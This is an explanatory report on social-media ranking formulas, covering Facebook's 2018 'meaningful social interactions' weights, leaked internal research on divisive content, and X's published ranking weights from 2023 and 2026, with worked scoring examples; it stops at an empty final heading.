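Suppose a woman posts a photograph of her new baby, and a newspaper's page posts a story about a disputed immigration law. Each post draws 80 actions, all from friends for the photograph and all from strangers for the story. The counts are invented, and the multiplier of 1 for friends is an assumption. Merrill and Oremus report the value of 15 points used here for a short comment.

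| Action | Points each | Baby photo: actions | Baby photo: points | News story: actions | News story: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Reaction emoji | 5 | 10 | 50 | 20 | 100 |
| Short comment | 15 | 8 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 2 | 60 | 25 | 750 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Significant reshare | 30 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 150 |
| Total before closeness | | 80 | 290 | 80 | 1,070 |
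| Total after closeness | | | 290 | | 321 |

The story beats the photo, 321 to 290, even though only strangers responded to it and the closeness multiplier cut its points by 70 percent. If each action had counted for one point before the multiplier was applied, the photo would have won, 80 to 24. The weights on comments and reshares cancel the preference that the multiplier was meant to give friends.

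The story wins narrowly and would lose with five fewer long comments. Many family posts, such as news of a death or a request for advice, also draw long comments. The table gives more points to any post that makes people write at length, and starting an argument is one reliable way to do that.

### Points from further down the chain

The example so far counts only responses to the post itself. Facebook also used "downstream MSI", which Hagey and Horwitz describe as a part of the algorithm that raised a post in a user's feed if people were likely to comment on it or share it as it moved down a chain of reshares. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked staff post about a later test, calls downstream MSI a "model" and proposes removing its value from the ranking, so it was a separate prediction that added to the score.

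Imagine that a user called Ana opens her feed. Facebook first estimates what she will do herself. For the baby photo it predicts a 0.20 chance of a like, a 0.05 chance of an emoji and a 0.02 chance of a short comment. Multiplying by the points gives 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.30, or 0.75. For the news story it predicts a 0.02 chance of a like, 0.03 of an emoji, 0.01 of a long comment and 0.02 of a plain reshare, which gives 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.10, or 0.57. On Ana's own behaviour the photo ranks first. (These figures leave closeness out.)

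The downstream part starts from the 0.02 chance that she reshares the story. If she does, suppose that her friends will respond with two long comments on average, worth 60 points, and that each reshare leads to 0.4 further reshares, which do equally well. The expected points from one reshare are then:

60 + (0.4 × 60) + (0.4² × 60) + … = 60 / (1 − 0.4) = 100

If Facebook counts downstream points in full, Ana's 2 percent chance of setting this off adds 0.02 × 100, or 2 points, to the story, raising its score from 0.57 to 2.57. The photo stays at 0.75 because Ana isn't expected to reshare a picture of someone else's baby.

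The story now ranks well above the photo in Ana's feed, although there is a 98 percent chance that she won't reshare it. Nearly four-fifths of its score comes from the predicted behaviour of other people. If each reshare led to an average of 0.7 further reshares instead of 0.4, one reshare by Ana would be worth 200 points instead of 100, so posts that people reshare in long chains gain the most.

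The real model would have learned its predictions from past chains, and the published descriptions don't include how heavily Facebook weighted those predictions. Facebook's parent company, Meta, still uses the general method, and lists among its current predictions how likely a user's friends are to comment on a post if the user shares it.

### What Facebook announced and tested

Zuckerberg announced the redesign on 11 January 2018. In a post quoted by Fortune (2018), he wrote that he was changing "the goal I give our product teams" from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful social interactions. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017), a post from the month before, had similarly argued that health and happiness depend heavily on the strength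 of a person's relationships. Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice and expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall.

He did not mention that engagement was already falling. Hagey and Horwitz found the commercial motive in memos and in a training video. In the video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, then added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. Both motives can be sincere, but the experiments behind the points measured whether people posted more. On the published evidence, then, the commercial aim influenced the size of the weights more than the research on well-being did.

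Mosseri's post was more specific about who would gain and lose. Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with friends and show those higher. Posts from friends and family would come before public content, and because space in the feed is limited, pages would reach fewer people. Pages whose posts prompted conversations between friends would lose less. His examples of what the new ranking would favour included "a news article or video prompting lots of discussion".

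Facebook chose, and announced, a preference for news that people talk about. Mosseri set one standard for the quality of that talk, writing that posts that goad people into commenting do not produce meaningful interaction and that Facebook would continue to demote them. He did not mention that a hostile comment would count for as much as a kind one, and neither his post nor Zuckerberg's gave any of the weights.

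A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that before launch the company ran three separate tests on some of its users, with the new score at different strengths. She said the change was based on a "significant amount" of internal and external research, and denied that it was a "sea change", since Facebook had already ranked posts by likes, comments and shares. Zuckerman thought such a change called for "thousands of different ways of testing it", because it rewired the whole network. Metz does not report what Facebook measured in the tests, which matters more than how many it ran.

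In August 2018, Facebook's tests found that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But Metz, working from a November 2019 research note, reports that time spent viewing the News Feed rose during 2018. The two accounts may rest on different measures, so it is unclear whether people spent less time on Facebook after the change.

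In April 2018, Facebook found that the new ranking was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. By the end of September, it had chosen 11 countries where it mixed MSI with more video. The company could evidently revise the balance within months when daily use fell.

### A target for teams

MSI became a target for staff as well as a way of ranking posts. The *Big Levers* post lists it, along with sessions (visits to the app), as a "core growth metric" for judging proposed safety measures. In 2020, employees proposed removing a boost for posts likely to travel through long chains of reshares. Zuckerberg was open to testing the change, but according to an internal memo, Facebook would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

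Haugen and Facebook gave different accounts of how far the target affected pay. Haugen told a Senate subcommittee in October 2021 that Facebook still tied employees' bonuses to the metric, as Good Morning America reported. Six months earlier, Facebook (2021) had told the Senate in writing that its performance reviews, which determine pay, were holistic and did "not turn on any single goal or metric". It listed engagement among its teams' goals, along with safety, security and the amount of objectionable content. Both statements could be true, since a team could lose part of its bonus for lowering MSI even if its managers also considered other goals. Facebook also said it would not call an organisation successful if its changes increased both engagement and problematic content. That rule could restrain a team only if someone measured problematic content as regularly as the points.

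## What Facebook's researchers found and what the company changed

In a message that Nieman Lab (2021) quotes, the employee who warned about the emoji weight asked, "to play devil's advocate", whether counting a reaction as five likes would give News Feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". This was a forecast, and other employees gathered evidence on it over the next three years. Some of their work was among the papers that Haugen copied.

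In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former employee who had worked on integrity, Facebook's term for limiting harmful content, describes those papers as mostly posts and comment threads from the company's internal network. Many of the people commenting had no part in the decisions they discussed. Since the released copies hide names and job titles, outsiders can't tell whether a warning came from the engineer who set a weight or from someone uninvolved. The devil's-advocate message proves that somebody saw the risk early, but not that the people choosing the weight took it seriously.

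The collection also leans toward research about harm, because Haugen had been on the Civic Integrity team, where people see a lot of it. In *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues report that her cache held more than 1,300 documents, of which Gizmodo published a part. The files are good evidence of what staff knew and when, but poor evidence of how common the problems were across the whole feed, and even poorer evidence of any effect on society.

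### Divisive posts and angry comments

In the summer of 2018, a few months after the launch of MSI, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. But Hagey and Horwitz also report that people found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, and that those from close connections were more trustworthy. The main problem was the weight on reshares and comments. Researchers wrote in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

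That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the posts going viral were the most divisive ones. His example was BuzzFeed's own "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters attacked BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with each other about race. Videos about the news and articles on animals or self-care struggled to spread. Peretti blamed MSI and wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

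Peretti had a motive for attacking the new ranking, because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for much of its audience and its traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of 2018. But his email complained about a post that had done well, which makes it more persuasive than a complaint about lost readers. A team of data scientists cited him in a memo that described "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content, such as politics and news".

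In November 2018 a Facebook researcher checked part of the complaint. According to Metz, the researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks on the link when they had more negative comments, and then found the same pattern for 13 other popular publishers and domains. The analysis measured clicks, not how far the ranking had spread each post. It also didn't show that negative comments caused the clicks, since a shocking story may draw both. Even so, it suggested that publishers had two reasons to provoke people, because under MSI the comments raised a post's ranking and the same posts brought more visitors to their sites. The researcher concluded that the financial incentives Facebook had created did "not appear to be aligned with our mission". The researcher also made a commercial argument in the memo, comparing such posts to fast food that customers would eventually learn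 to avoid.

### Political parties and negative messages

On 1 April 2019, Facebook researchers who had travelled around the European Union wrote up their conversations with political parties. Several parties said that MSI had changed politics for the worse. They claimed that engagement with positive and policy posts had fallen so sharply that they had to publish far more negative ones. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative. Parties in Spain said they tried not to attack their opponents but that "you use what works". The researchers had heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

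CBS News' *European political parties complained Facebook is forcing them to take more extreme policy positions* quotes another line from the report. The parties felt that the change had pushed them towards negative messages and was "leading them into more extreme policy positions". A shift in policy is a much larger claim than a change of tone, and it rests on the parties' own accounts. Parties that had decided to attack their opponents may have found it convenient to blame an algorithm.

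An outside analyst found partial support for the Polish complaint. Dominik Batorski of the analytics firm Sotrender examined the parties' official pages, according to a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). He found that negative messages were more likely to be widely shared after 2018, whereas a mixture of positive and negative posts had done well before then. But the opposition party, Civic Platform, had turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections and well before MSI, and the governing party, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Much of the fighting also took place outside the official pages Batorski studied. The figure of 80 percent therefore remains one unnamed team's estimate of its own posts.

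Facebook's spokeswoman Dani Lever objected that reactions and comments don't show how many people saw a post, which only Facebook can count. The objection is fair, and it applies to most outside evidence from this period. Kevin Reuning reports in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* that engagement with Republican pages rose on Facebook that autumn but not on Twitter, and that nobody could establish the cause without seeing the algorithm.

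The Spanish case shows how hard it is to isolate one cause. Constella Intelligence, a digital security firm, measured a 43 percent increase in insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish political and social debate. The increase came in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, and those clashes would probably have made people angrier under any ranking formula.

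### Which posts drew angry reactions

In 2019, Facebook's data scientists examined which posts drew which emoji reactions. Angry reactions were "much more frequent" on low-quality political news, political misinformation, toxic political posts, health misinformation and anti-vaccine posts, Merrill and Oremus report. "Haha" and "wow" were also more common on toxic posts and misinformation. Research from the same year said political figures had "weaponized" the angry reaction.

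These correlations show that anger was a worse sign of quality than love, but not that every angry reaction marked a bad post. Staff made this point. One called anger a "core human emotion", and another argued that posts provoking anger might be essential to protest movements against corrupt governments.

Merrill and Oremus conclude that for three years Facebook systematically promoted some of the worst material on its platform. The formula gave angry reactions a positive weight, which lifted any post likely to draw them, but Merrill and Oremus give no figure for how much further such posts travelled.

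The totals suggest that the weight on angry reactions barely affected most posts but could greatly raise the score of a divisive one. According to a 2020 document, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. That is about one angry reaction for every 147 likes. At that rate, a post with 1,000 likes would have about 7 angry reactions, which would add 35 points at the original weight of five. A hypothetical post with 1,000 likes and 1,000 angry reactions would gain 5,000 points from the angry reactions, raising its score sixfold. These sums ignore closeness between users.

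In 2019 a data scientist discovered that Facebook's scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as high as a billion. When Facebook's systems classified a post as harmful, they might halve its score, which was enough to push an ordinary post far down the feed. A post with a billion points would still have 500 million, so the worst viral posts could stay at the top. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

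### From five points to zero

Facebook cut the weight on angry reactions three times:

| Date | Weight of "angry", in likes | Weight of "love", in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September to October 2020 | 0 | 2 |

The table follows Merrill and Oremus, who report that the 2018 cut applied to all the emoji. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, a critique of their article, says only "angry" fell to four that year. The Post's version is more likely to be right, because Metz found that all reactions still had the same weight when a Facebook employee was writing in December 2019.

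In April 2019 Facebook introduced a way to demote posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions, though Merrill and Oremus found no record of where it applied or what it achieved. In July staff circulated a proposal to reduce the value of several emoji reactions to that of a like, or to nothing. Another proposal, late in the year, would have kept "love" and "sad" worth four likes because they were safer. An employee argued that this would be an easy fix and raise fewer policy concerns than trying to detect toxic comments.

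Facebook rejected the worldwide version at the last minute. An employee later explained that "the voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types". The proposal's supporters needed senior staff to accept that different emotions could have different values. The company already had evidence that equal weights gave an advantage to misinformation, even though counting anger and love equally looked neutral.

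In 2020, further research found that people consistently disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers, and Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction to 1.5. Then, in a proposal dated 31 July, staff chose between 0 and 0.5 for "angry". According to the document, as quoted by Metz, they had consulted "Comms", the communications department, on whether one number was "more externally defendable", so public relations had some part in the final choice, alongside the research. An internal post of 15 September announced that the new weights would take effect around 1 October, which explains why some accounts date the change to September and others to October.

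Facebook's data scientists found that after the angry reaction's weight went to zero, users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before. Merrill and Oremus give no percentages. Facebook was also changing other parts of MSI at about the same time, including the value of "love" and the treatment of deleted and single-character comments, so it is hard to be sure how much of the improvement came from the angry weight alone. The finding that activity didn't fall is easier to believe, because ordinary posts got so few angry reactions that ignoring them would have left most of the feed in nearly the same order.

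Techdirt mainly complained that the Post's headline, about five points for anger and one for a like, left out that "love" had also earned five. Will Oremus replied that the bigger story was how arbitrary early decisions, made for business reasons, became the status quo. Techdirt answered that Facebook kept revising the weight. Both have a point, since Facebook first cut the weight within about a year but did not treat anger differently from love until 2020, at least a year after its own researchers had found a reason to.

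### Reshares and downstream MSI

The emoji were a small part of the formula. Reshares worried the integrity staff more, because they carried posts to people who were neither friends nor followers of the original poster. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of such posts, known as "deep reshares". Staff later turned to downstream MSI, the part of the score based on what people further down the reshare chain would do.

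Early tests showed that reducing downstream MSI for posts about civic matters and health reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. The press reports don't give the size of the reduction.

Because the change covered only two subjects, software had to recognise a political post as political before the change could apply to it. Facebook staff wrote in the leaked *Big Levers* post that their classifier missed many civic posts in countries at risk of violence. They planned a month-long experiment in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States to find out which of three changes best reduced inflammatory posts. The first would remove downstream MSI from every post, whatever its subject. The second would slow posts that were spreading quickly through reshares, and the third would demote posts that people had reshared at least twice in a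 chain.

Staff thought such general rules would be easier to defend than judgments about individual posts. A colleague asked whether the evidence linking long chains to misinformation came only from the United States, and was told that Facebook had already demoted posts from long chains in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and seen inflammatory content fall.

Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, took the wider proposal to Zuckerberg in April 2020. She reported afterwards that he didn't think Facebook "could go broad" with it, because it might lower MSI. By then even the commercial case for protecting MSI had weakened. Metz reports that Facebook's own ranking team had concluded in early 2019 that raising MSI was no longer an effective way to increase visits.

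### Proposals that leaders declined or weakened

Engagement was one of several recorded reasons for rejecting proposals. The others appear most fully in an earlier leak, which Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) reported in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*. A slide from a 2018 presentation included a warning to executives that "our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness". A team called Common Ground proposed features to reduce hostility between groups, and admitted that some were "antigrowth" and would require Facebook to "take a moral stance". Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, called efforts to make conversation more civil "paternalistic", according to people who heard him.

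One of the disputed proposals concerned weights directly. Someone who likes, shares or comments on 1,500 posts influences an engagement-based ranking far more than someone who does this with 15, and Facebook found that its most active accounts were much more partisan than average. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led integrity work on News Feed, wanted to reduce the spread of posts that these accounts disproportionately favoured, an idea his team called Sparing Sharing.

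Kaplan and other executives objected that the proposal would punish harmless enthusiasts, such as a Girl Scout troop promoting its cookies. Kaplan later said he didn't remember the example but had been concerned about publishers with keen followers. Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting and told the team to go ahead but cut the weighting by 80 percent. The chief executive set this weight himself, knowing which kinds of posts it would affect.

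Another reason was fear of seeming biased. Facebook had found more accounts and publishers of this kind on the American far right than on the far left, so even a rule against clickbait affected conservative material more. Uribe agreed that his proposal did this in the United States, but said it had the opposite effect in other countries. Republicans were already unhappy about the ranking changes. Party leaders met Facebook executives in June 2018 to complain about them, and Donald Trump's former digital director, Brad Parscale, told Hagey and Horwitz that "healthy" was a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative videos.

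Later documents describe the same concern. In *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe an August 2019 post in which an employee said a boost for high-quality news had been rejected because of expected accusations of anti-conservative bias. A year later, staff proposed to stop the feed from recommending highly partisan pages, and the public relations and policy teams appear to have blocked the proposal for similar reasons. Facebook had earlier said, about a different update from around the 2016 election, that it "did not build and withhold" feed changes because of their effect on one party. The later posts don't directly contradict that statement, but they make it harder to accept as a description of how the company worked.

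Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, defended the company in general terms in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021). He accused the newspaper of picking quotations from individual leaks and denied that Facebook ignored inconvenient research. He argued that some ideas have drawbacks worse than the problem they would fix. That is true of any large system, and Kaplan said he and others had approved some changes to improve civic discussion. But Clegg did not discuss the MSI weights, and in Stepanov's case the recorded drawback was a possible fall in MSI itself.

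### Live video after 6 January

Facebook capped the weight for live video under more pressure. The cap was one of its "Break the Glass" measures, the emergency steps it took after the attack on the Capitol. Some of these steps reinstated safety efforts the company had earlier undone. Live video had spread footage of both the riot and the previous year's protests after the killing of George Floyd, so the cap would have affected both kinds of event.

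Facebook called the emergency measures "blunt instruments" in *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo written for staff just before Haugen's first television interview. It wrote that it had limited live videos that its systems predicted might relate to the election, which also reduced the reach of many ordinary videos. That sounds narrower than a cap on all live video, and the memo may refer to a separate measure. Facebook kept some of the emergency steps until February 2021 and made a few permanent, such as not recommending political groups. The memo doesn't list the weight of 60 among them.

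### Facebook's defence of MSI

The same memo contains the company's fullest answer on MSI. Facebook argued that research on well-being had heavily influenced the change, and that seeing more of friends and family inevitably meant seeing more of a "rogue uncle" with extreme views. It denied being the chief cause of polarisation, arguing that political division in the United States had been growing for decades before social media, and that polarisation had fallen in some countries where many people use Facebook. It added that WhatsApp, which has no ranking algorithm, also carries polarising messages.

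These are good arguments against blaming Facebook for most of the division in a country. They don't rebut the narrower complaint from its own staff that MSI rewarded angrier posts than the previous ranking had. A ranking change could make a feed nastier without being the main cause of a country's divisions, and it could do so even while polarisation there was falling for other reasons. The memo also cites the low share of hate speech on the platform, about 0.05 percent. But an attack on a political opponent usually isn't hate speech, so that figure is weak evidence about the incentives the Polish and Spanish parties described.

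Zuckerberg called it "deeply illogical" to think Facebook would promote anger for profit, saying advertisers don't want to appear beside it. He had expected MSI to reduce the time people spent on Facebook but help the business in the long term. Nieman Lab quotes him as saying recent changes had cut time on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, which Fortune (2018) gives as roughly 5 percent. He released that figure with results for the last quarter of 2017, less than three weeks after announcing MSI, so it can't measure what MSI did over the following year. Executives told investors at the same time that the changes would not reduce advertising revenue. According to the November 2019 research note that Metz read, MSI increased revenue during 2018.

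### Political posts since 2021

Facebook began testing feeds with less political content in February 2021, and by August it had adopted part of what the integrity team had asked for. Facebook's *Political Content in Feeds* (2021) said that some engagement signals showed what people valued better than others, and that the company was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the change also gave more weight to signals such as the chance of negative feedback. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of feed ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

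This was an explicit decision about a class of content, and news publishers seem to have lost visibility as a result. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) compares reactions to news posts with reactions to posts from organisations such as Walmart, Disney and the National Football League, which a policy on news should not have affected. The comparison helps separate a change in how Facebook treated news from a general decline in activity on the platform, although reactions are an indirect measure of how many people saw a post.

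On 7 January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would replace independent fact-checkers with notes written by users (Tech Policy Press, 2025) and bring political posts back into people's recommendations. Kaplan, by then chief global affairs officer, said the new system would let the community decide when posts needed more context. The announcement concerned which posts Meta would label or recommend and did not include any weights. By 2026, a search procedure set the weights for Instagram's feed, so an argument like the one over whether an angry face should count for four points or zero would have to be about the choice of metrics.

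## What published code shows: Twitter in 2023 and X in 2026

Facebook's weights became public through a leak. Twitter released its own in 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, which he later renamed X. X published a new set on 13 August 2026 and has since revised it publicly. No other major social network publishes its ranking code, so X gives outsiders a rare chance to see a company change its weights.

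### The weights of 2023

On 31 March 2023 Twitter put much of its recommendation code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. X's introductory page for that code describes a "light ranker", which helps make a first selection of posts, and a "heavy ranker", a neural network that ranks the candidates. The page contains no weights. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan explained that Twitter adjusted the formula too often to keep it with the code, and so published it separately. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists many of the values under their names in the software, and Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give those for likes, retweets and replies:

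| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Compared with a like |
|---|---|---|
| Reply that the post's author engages with | 75 | 150 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 27 |
| Click through to a profile | 12 | 24 |
| Click that Twitter counted as "good" (two versions) | 11 or 10 | 22 or 20 |
| Retweet | 1 | 2 |
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Playing at least half of a video | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Negative feedback, such as "not interested" | −74 | −148 |
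| Report | −369 | −738 |

Readers got these priorities wrong almost immediately. On 1 April a post that Social Media Today reproduced put likes at "30x", retweets at "20x" and replies at "1x", nearly the reverse of the table. Those figures probably came from the light ranker, an earlier stage of the process, which pashanomics found in *Twitter Algorithm Review* to weight likes and retweets above replies.

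Both NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* and Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) equate a reply with 27 retweets, but with the values in the table it is worth 27 likes, or 13.5 retweets. The discrepancy may come from confusing likes with retweets or from using an earlier version of the file, since Narayanan noted that Twitter had already updated it once.

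Twitter's code also multiplied the scores of posts from paying subscribers by between two and four. A higher score moves a post up the list, but how many more people then see it depends on which posts it competes with and how people respond to it. Narayanan warned that the multiplier did not mean two to four times as many readers.

### The weights of August 2026

In January 2026 X released code for a rebuilt system in which a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, predicts what users will do. *X's algorithm source code drops*, from PPC Land, quotes X's claim to have eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system". *X just open sourced its algorithm*, from the newsletter helloai, reports the same sentence in a further release on 15 May. Neither release included the values of the weights. X said in January that it had left them out "for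 security reasons".

The release of 13 August included the weights. Antipov (2026) reports most of the main ones in a Russian article, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). The figure for viewing time comes from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide whose author went through the code with the help of AI.

| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 | Compared with a like |
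|---|---|---|
| Sharing the post by copying its link | 20 | 40 |
| Reply | 5 | 10 |
| Quoting the post | 5 | 10 |
| Sending it in a direct message | 5 | 10 |
| Following the author | 4 | 8 |
| Ordinary share | 2 | 4 |
| Repost | 1 | 2 |
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Click on an outside link | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 | 0.008 |
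| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −62.4 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −86.4 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −117.6 |
| Report | −234 | −468 |

These numbers are compatible with the claim about hand-engineered features only if "feature" is read narrowly, as a piece of information that goes into a prediction model. In the older system, engineers designed many features themselves, such as the number of people you follow who had liked a post. The new model learns its own patterns from a user's history of likes, replies and other actions. The weights are still in a configuration file, and X applies them to the model's roughly sixty predictions.

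The file contains many similar settings. X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if you don't follow its author, and reduces the scores of later posts when it is ranking several by the same author. It can lift a new post by someone with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in the feed. A setting of 0.65 controls how far X will depart from the ranking to make the feed more varied.

A search procedure could have proposed some of these values, as one does for Instagram. The negative weights, at least, look as if somebody adjusted them. Dividing all four by 1.2 gives whole numbers (26, 36, 49 and 195), so X may have started with those and raised each by 20 percent.

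### Why a rare action needs a large number

Many people read the table as a list of points for each action. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, described replies as worth about 5 points "per action". Malk, in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, wrote that "One report can destroy your entire post." Others divided the 234 for a report by the 0.5 for a like and concluded that one report cancelled 468 likes.

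X's engineers added an explanation to the code on 14 August. The weights apply to one viewer's predicted reactions, not to the likes or reports a post has already received. Because the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, reports would hardly affect the score without a large weight.

Suppose the model gives a viewer a 0.10 chance of liking a post, a 0.02 chance of replying and a 0.0001 chance of reporting it:

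- Likes add 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05.
- Replies add 0.02 × 5 = 0.10.
- Reports take off 0.0001 × 234 = 0.023.

The post's score is about 0.127. The possibility of a report subtracts less than half of what the possibility of a like adds, although the weight on reports is 468 times as large.

If this viewer's predicted chance of reporting the post were ten times higher, at 0.001, the penalty for reports would be 0.234 and the score would fall below zero. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X compresses all negative scores into a narrow band just above zero, so the post would rank below every post whose score was positive before this step. A large negative weight therefore makes little difference to most posts, but it can effectively remove a post from the feeds of people with a higher predicted chance of reporting it.

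The same explanation applies to organised campaigns to report someone's posts. Antipov reports that, according to X, a report mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who made it, and that the ranking model ignores it unless the post had appeared in that person's home feed. If fifty people follow a link from a group chat and report a post, their reports should therefore have little effect on its ranking. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that the reports might still affect the post through moderation or another system.

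Twitter had given a similar reason for its weights in 2023. According to its explanation in *Engagement Weight Calculator*, engineers originally chose the weights so that each kind of action would contribute a nearly equal amount to the score on average. They later adjusted them "to optimize for platform metrics". Li and Gao suggest another reason for the high weight on replies, that writing one takes effort and so reveals more about a post's quality. Facebook's engineers had made that argument for emoji reactions, but by Twitter's own account, replies started with a high weight because they were rare.

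Even a rule that every action should contribute equally involves choices about value, because someone must decide what counts as a separate action. The 2023 formula had one term for a reply and another for a reply that the post's author engages with, so it counted conversation twice. The 2026 formula has separate terms for sharing a post, sending it in a message and copying its link. If each contributed as much as likes did, sharing would have three times the influence of liking.

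Rarity also makes the published weights hard to interpret. A reply has ten times the weight of a like, but whether X favours replies depends on how often people reply:

| Replies for every 100 likes | Average contribution of likes | Average contribution of replies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.02 × 5 = 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.002 × 5 = 0.01 |

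With the same weights in every row, replies contribute twice as much as likes in the first row and only a fifth as much in the last. X has said roughly how rare reports are, but the accounts of its note give no such figure for replies or copied links. The 20 points for a copied link might reflect a strong preference for posts that people send to friends outside X, or might only make up for how rarely people copy links.

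The comparison between 2023 and 2026 has the same problem. The weight on a reply fell from 13.5 to 5, but this doesn't by itself show that X decided to care less about replies, because X had also replaced the model that makes the predictions. If the new model gives replies higher probabilities than the old one did, a smaller weight could leave their influence unchanged.

### Revisions from August to December 2026

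X has changed some of the weights since August. It has raised the penalty for "not interested" four times:

| Date in 2026 | Weight on "not interested" | Increase in the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| August | −43.2 | |
| Late September | −47.52 | 10 percent |
| Mid-October | −52.272 | 10 percent |
| Early November | −53.07 | 1.5 percent |
| Early December | −55.72 | 5 percent |

The first two increases are exactly 10 percent, and the last is 5 percent, allowing for rounding. These changes suggest that a person or an automated test tried raising the existing value by a fixed percentage and kept the result, rather than making a new estimate of how much a user's displeasure should count.

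X increased the penalty for "not interested" between August and early December, but it raised the weight on a like proportionally more, from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty therefore fell from 86.4 times the weight on a like to 78.7 times. It grew relative to the weights on a copied link and a follow, which stayed at 20 and 4. The weight on a report also stayed the same, so the ratio behind the claim about 468 likes is now about 331.

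Other changes concern what X predicts. In October Musk announced models that would better estimate how long people look at a post and whether they read it to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* described this as a shift away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. But IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) notes that X did not explain how it would introduce the models or how much weight they would have relative to existing signals.

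The August formula already gave 0.004 points for each second of predicted viewing, so 125 seconds added as much as a like predicted with certainty. A better model for predicting viewing time could increase its influence even if that weight stayed the same. If the old model predicted about ten seconds for nearly every post, viewing time would barely affect their order. A model that could tell which posts would be viewed for two seconds and which for two minutes would give them different scores.

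In 2023 Narayanan welcomed the fact that Twitter's formula apparently left out viewing time. He argued that rewarding it promotes trashy posts that people can't help staring at but would never choose to share. Musk's interest in whether people finish reading may be an attempt to separate that kind of attention from real interest, though people can also read an infuriating post to the end.

### Posts that fish for replies

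A single weight on replies treats an answer to a real question the same as an answer to "Comment YES if you agree". X has begun to separate them. On 19 November it added labels, initially switched off, for posts that push people to reply, share or click. The labels are assigned by Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI. In early December X started checking them on the top 200 candidate posts for each feed.

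X says that predicted replies "are not counted" when it ranks a post with the reply label. With the August weights, the post in the earlier example would lose the 0.10 it gained from replies and fall from 0.127 to 0.027. The public code doesn't include the final switch that would apply this in the ranking, so outsiders can't confirm that labelled posts are already losing points.

X has also written, but not switched on, a measure it calls "negativity". It would cut the scores of posts from strangers by 70 percent if they drew more than 7 reposts for every 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual. The ranking formula currently gives a predicted repost twice the August weight of a like, so reposting would raise such a post's score until it passed that ratio, and then sharply lower it. Somebody at X evidently suspects that a high proportion of reposts is a sign of hostility, and Facebook's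 researchers had a similar worry about reshares.

### The reasons X has given

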